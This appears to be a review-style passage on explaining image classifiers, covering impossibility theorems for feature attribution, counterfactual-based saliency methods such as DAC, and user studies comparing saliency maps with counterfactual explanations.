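A map that explains the right score may still be a poor guide to what would happen if the image changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the change in score from the reference image. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

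The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the score responds when a feature moves by at most δ from its current value. It requires the reference to lie at least partly outside that range, as a black reference usually does. It also requires the possible models to be varied enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size.

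A single pixel is enough to see the problem. Completeness then fixes the credit at f(x) − f(x′), whichever method calculates it. Take a pixel with brightness 0.8, a black reference and changes of up to 0.1:

| Score between 0.7 and 0.9 | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Credit | Effect of brightening the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | score rises |
| falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | score falls |
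| stays at 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | score rises |

The pixel gets the same credit in three networks that respond to it differently. The first and last networks behave identically near the photograph, but the pixel gets different credit in each. Linearity extends the problem to whole images, because a network can be a sum in which any of these functions is one pixel's term.

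Now suppose the user tries to tell two behaviours apart from the credit alone, such as a rising and a falling score. Let specificity be the chance of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable network. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, and no rule based on the credits can guarantee a better trade-off.

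The theorem concerns the least favourable case. It rules out a guarantee for all networks, but the maps of a particular trained network could still be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at average cases. For the simple models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under certain references the credit has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

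They then trained ten networks on each of three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing, both at predicting the direction of the change and at picking out the pixels the score was most sensitive to. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were also close to guessing, although the theorem doesn't cover them, so completeness can't be the whole explanation. The test is also harsh, since a single pixel rarely matters much to an image classifier and users mostly ask about regions. The results on tabular data fit the theorem better. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on these data, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP mostly did not.

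Despite the theorem, the credits for a linear model do show how the score responds to each feature, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. A complete map still correctly divides up the total change in score from the reference to the photograph, even if it can't predict the effect of a different change. The theorem doesn't cover methods such as RISE, whose values don't add up to that total, but this isn't evidence that they do better.

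The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to change the feature and run the model. If the score can change by at most L per unit of input, n random trials detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ with probability

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough to detect the effect of one pixel 92% of the time. Detecting the effect of ten pixels together over 90% of the time takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials required grows exponentially with the number of features. A counterfactual amounts to one well-chosen trial. Running the edited image through the classifier shows what happens for that edit, but not for any other.

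Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, also object to maps on practical grounds. They conclude from their experiments that maps provide too little information about the network's accuracy, how its classes relate to one another, and the effect of modifying the image. They also consider the existing tests unfair because each builds in its own assumptions. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) cites their work for the related problem that a map may fail to reveal a shortcut in some images even when the model consistently uses it.

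Counterfactuals are better suited to filling two of these gaps, since they modify an image to move it from one class to another. But a single edited image shows as little as a single saliency map about how often the classifier is wrong.

### Building a map from a counterfactual

Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, combine the two kinds of explanation. Their method, DAC, uses a counterfactual first to make a saliency map and then to test it:

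1. For each pair of classes, train a cycle-GAN, a generative model that learns to translate images of either class into the other. The classifier plays no part in this training.
2. Translate a real image $x_R$ of class i into an image $x_C$ of class j, and keep the pair only if the classifier gives class j a probability of at least 80%.
3. Use an attribution method to divide the difference between the two images' scores among the pixels.
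4. Paste the highest-rated pixels of $x_R$ into $x_C$, and measure how far the probability of class i recovers.

With Integrated Gradients, step 3 uses the real image as the reference, the counterfactual as the image to explain and class j as the target class. A black pixel can now get credit, but no pixel gets credit unless the generator changed it.

The test in step 4 resembles an insertion test, but the fill is a realistic image of the other class instead of black or blur. Eckstein and colleagues soften the edges of the pasted regions to avoid visible seams. The DAC score is the area under the curve of recovered probability against the share of the image pasted. A high score means a small region was enough to restore the original class.

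The four datasets are MNIST, Synapses, Disc-A and Disc-B. Synapses contains electron microscope images from fruit fly brains, and the classifier has to name the neurotransmitter that each synapse releases, which human experts can't do from the images. In Disc-A, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even. Each Disc-B image shows two of three shapes, and the class is the missing shape. The table gives DAC scores for three methods in their new form (D) and their ordinary form. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference image.

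| Dataset | Integrated Gradients, D / ordinary | DeepLIFT, D / ordinary | Grad-CAM, D / ordinary | Pixel difference | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.75 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.43 | 0.62 / 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Disc-A | 0.90 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Disc-B | 0.91 / 0.48 | 0.91 / 0.51 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

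The D versions always score higher, but the comparison heavily favours them. Pasting a pixel that is the same in both images changes nothing, and the ordinary methods cannot identify those pixels. The method in the "pixel difference" column subtracts one image from the other without using the classifier, yet it does as well as the D version of Integrated Gradients on MNIST, Disc-A and Disc-B. Most of the gain on those datasets therefore comes from having a good counterfactual. On Synapses, however, attribution raises the score from 0.63 to as much as 0.79, probably because the generator changes many things that don't affect the classifier's output.

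Disc-B shows most clearly what a counterfactual can add. For an image in the class "no triangles", the deciding feature is a missing shape, so an ordinary saliency map has no triangle to highlight. Ordinary Integrated Gradients did no better than a random map. The counterfactual contains the missing triangle, so a map of the difference between the two images can mark it.

DAC is impractical for classifiers with many classes because it needs a cycle-GAN for every pair of classes. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and the 1,000 ImageNet classes make 499,500. The classes also have to look fairly similar, since a cycle-GAN is unlikely to turn a mouse into a tree. Eckstein and colleagues leave out every image whose translation failed, so the scores cover only images with an available counterfactual.

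IG2, another variant of Integrated Gradients, doesn't require training a generator. It starts from the photograph and takes gradient steps that bring the network's internal features closer to those of an image from another class. The endpoint becomes the reference image, and the steps replace the straight path used in Integrated Gradients. Since no generator keeps the steps realistic, the endpoint may be closer to an adversarial example than to a picture of the other class. DiffCAM, a newer class activation method, similarly contrasts the photograph with a set of reference images. It can mark where the photograph differs from the set, but it doesn't produce an edited image to run through the classifier.

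### Studies with people

Many researchers compare explanations by testing whether they help people. This measures usefulness rather than faithfulness, but it puts maps and counterfactuals on a common scale. However, Delaney and colleagues cite a survey which found that only about 7% of counterfactual methods had been specifically tested on users.

Goyal and colleagues, who developed the search that swaps regions between two photographs, ran one of the first studies with images. According to Delaney and colleagues, participants were 77.8% accurate when they saw counterfactual regions, 74.3% when they saw regions from an ordinary feature explanation, and 71.1% with no explanation. The study had only 26 participants, and the differences were significant only at confidence levels of 87% and 51%, below the usual 95%. Delaney and colleagues estimate that the design needed more than 100 people.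 The order of the results favors counterfactuals, but chance could easily have produced it.

Two other studies that they review differ on whether counterfactuals help. Akula and colleagues found that their own counterfactual method, CoCoX, beat nine others, including LIME and Grad-CAM. But they divided 20 experts among ten groups and showed each person five test images, so CoCoX's result with experts is based on ten answers. Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people draw common objects for a classifier to name. When the classifier got a drawing wrong, examples of the right class improved people's understanding of the system, but similar drawings from other classes, a simple kind of counterfactual, did not. Each person could see drawings from three different classes at once, which may have confused them.

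Mertes and colleagues compared generated counterfactuals with saliency maps. Their method, GANterfactual, edits chest X-rays until a pneumonia classifier changes its prediction. People without medical training predicted the classifier's decisions better with these images than with LIME or relevance propagation maps. This is good evidence that counterfactuals can be more useful for a task with two classes and diffuse visual signs, where highlighting part of a lung doesn't show what made it look diseased.

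Counterfactuals should also help people more than having no explanation method. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, tested this with a classifier that distinguishes two kinds of cartoon animal, mainly by the position of their legs. In the training images, the class was also correlated with the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks. The researchers recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw counterfactuals, another saw "concepts" (sets of images with highlighted regions that the network represents in similar ways), and a third saw only a grid of ordinary images sorted by the classifier's logit. Participants then judged which attributes affected the classifier's predictions.

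The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, which can turn its internal features z back into an image exactly. The class score is $w^{\top}z+b$, so moving the features along w changes it by a known amount:

$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w),\qquad \Delta s=\alpha\,w^{\top}w$$

Here φ is the part of the network that turns an image into features. The classifier itself generates the edited image, so there is no separate generator that could add its own features. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

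| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | no | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | no | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Overall | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid (p = 0.44). They helped people notice the legs and the colour, but also led some people to think that the background mattered. The background did change slightly in the counterfactuals, by 0.045 compared with 0.662 for the legs. Those participants were partly right, because changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 3.9% for block shape, although the background's effect had no consistent direction. A counterfactual can therefore reflect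 the classifier accurately and still mislead people about how much each change matters.

Sixt and colleagues didn't test saliency maps, so their results can't be used to rank maps against counterfactuals. But participants' trouble with concept-based explanations suggests that they would have struggled with maps too. They complained that a highlighted animal could indicate either colour or shape, which occupy the same pixels.

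People make larger edits than necessary when they correct misclassified images, and instructions don't fully prevent this. Delaney and colleagues told half of the 42 students who corrected digits to make the smallest possible changes. Their edits were smaller than the other students', but still much larger than those of an algorithm that minimises the change. In a pilot with sketches, the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom. People corrected this by adding rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels almost invisibly. A minimal edit may describe more accurately where the classifier's decision changes, but adding rotor blades may be a more helpful explanation.

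*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that automatic scores, which could otherwise replace most user studies, often don't predict which maps help people. Two studies, one by Nguyen and colleagues and one by Kim and colleagues, found that scores for locating the object didn't indicate how well people could use a map to judge whether a prediction was correct. Colin and colleagues found no link between faithfulness scores and how well people could anticipate a classifier's answers.

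Kares and colleagues then ran an experiment with 166 people, each of whom saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. Participants had to estimate, among other things, how accurate the classifier was. The three groups didn't differ in trust or satisfaction. Grad-CAM improved people's judgements of the classifier most. Guided backpropagation had the best automatic scores overall, even though its maps had stayed the same in the original randomisation test when random weights replaced the trained ones. Some automatic scores were associated with people's understanding, but often in a counterintuitive way.
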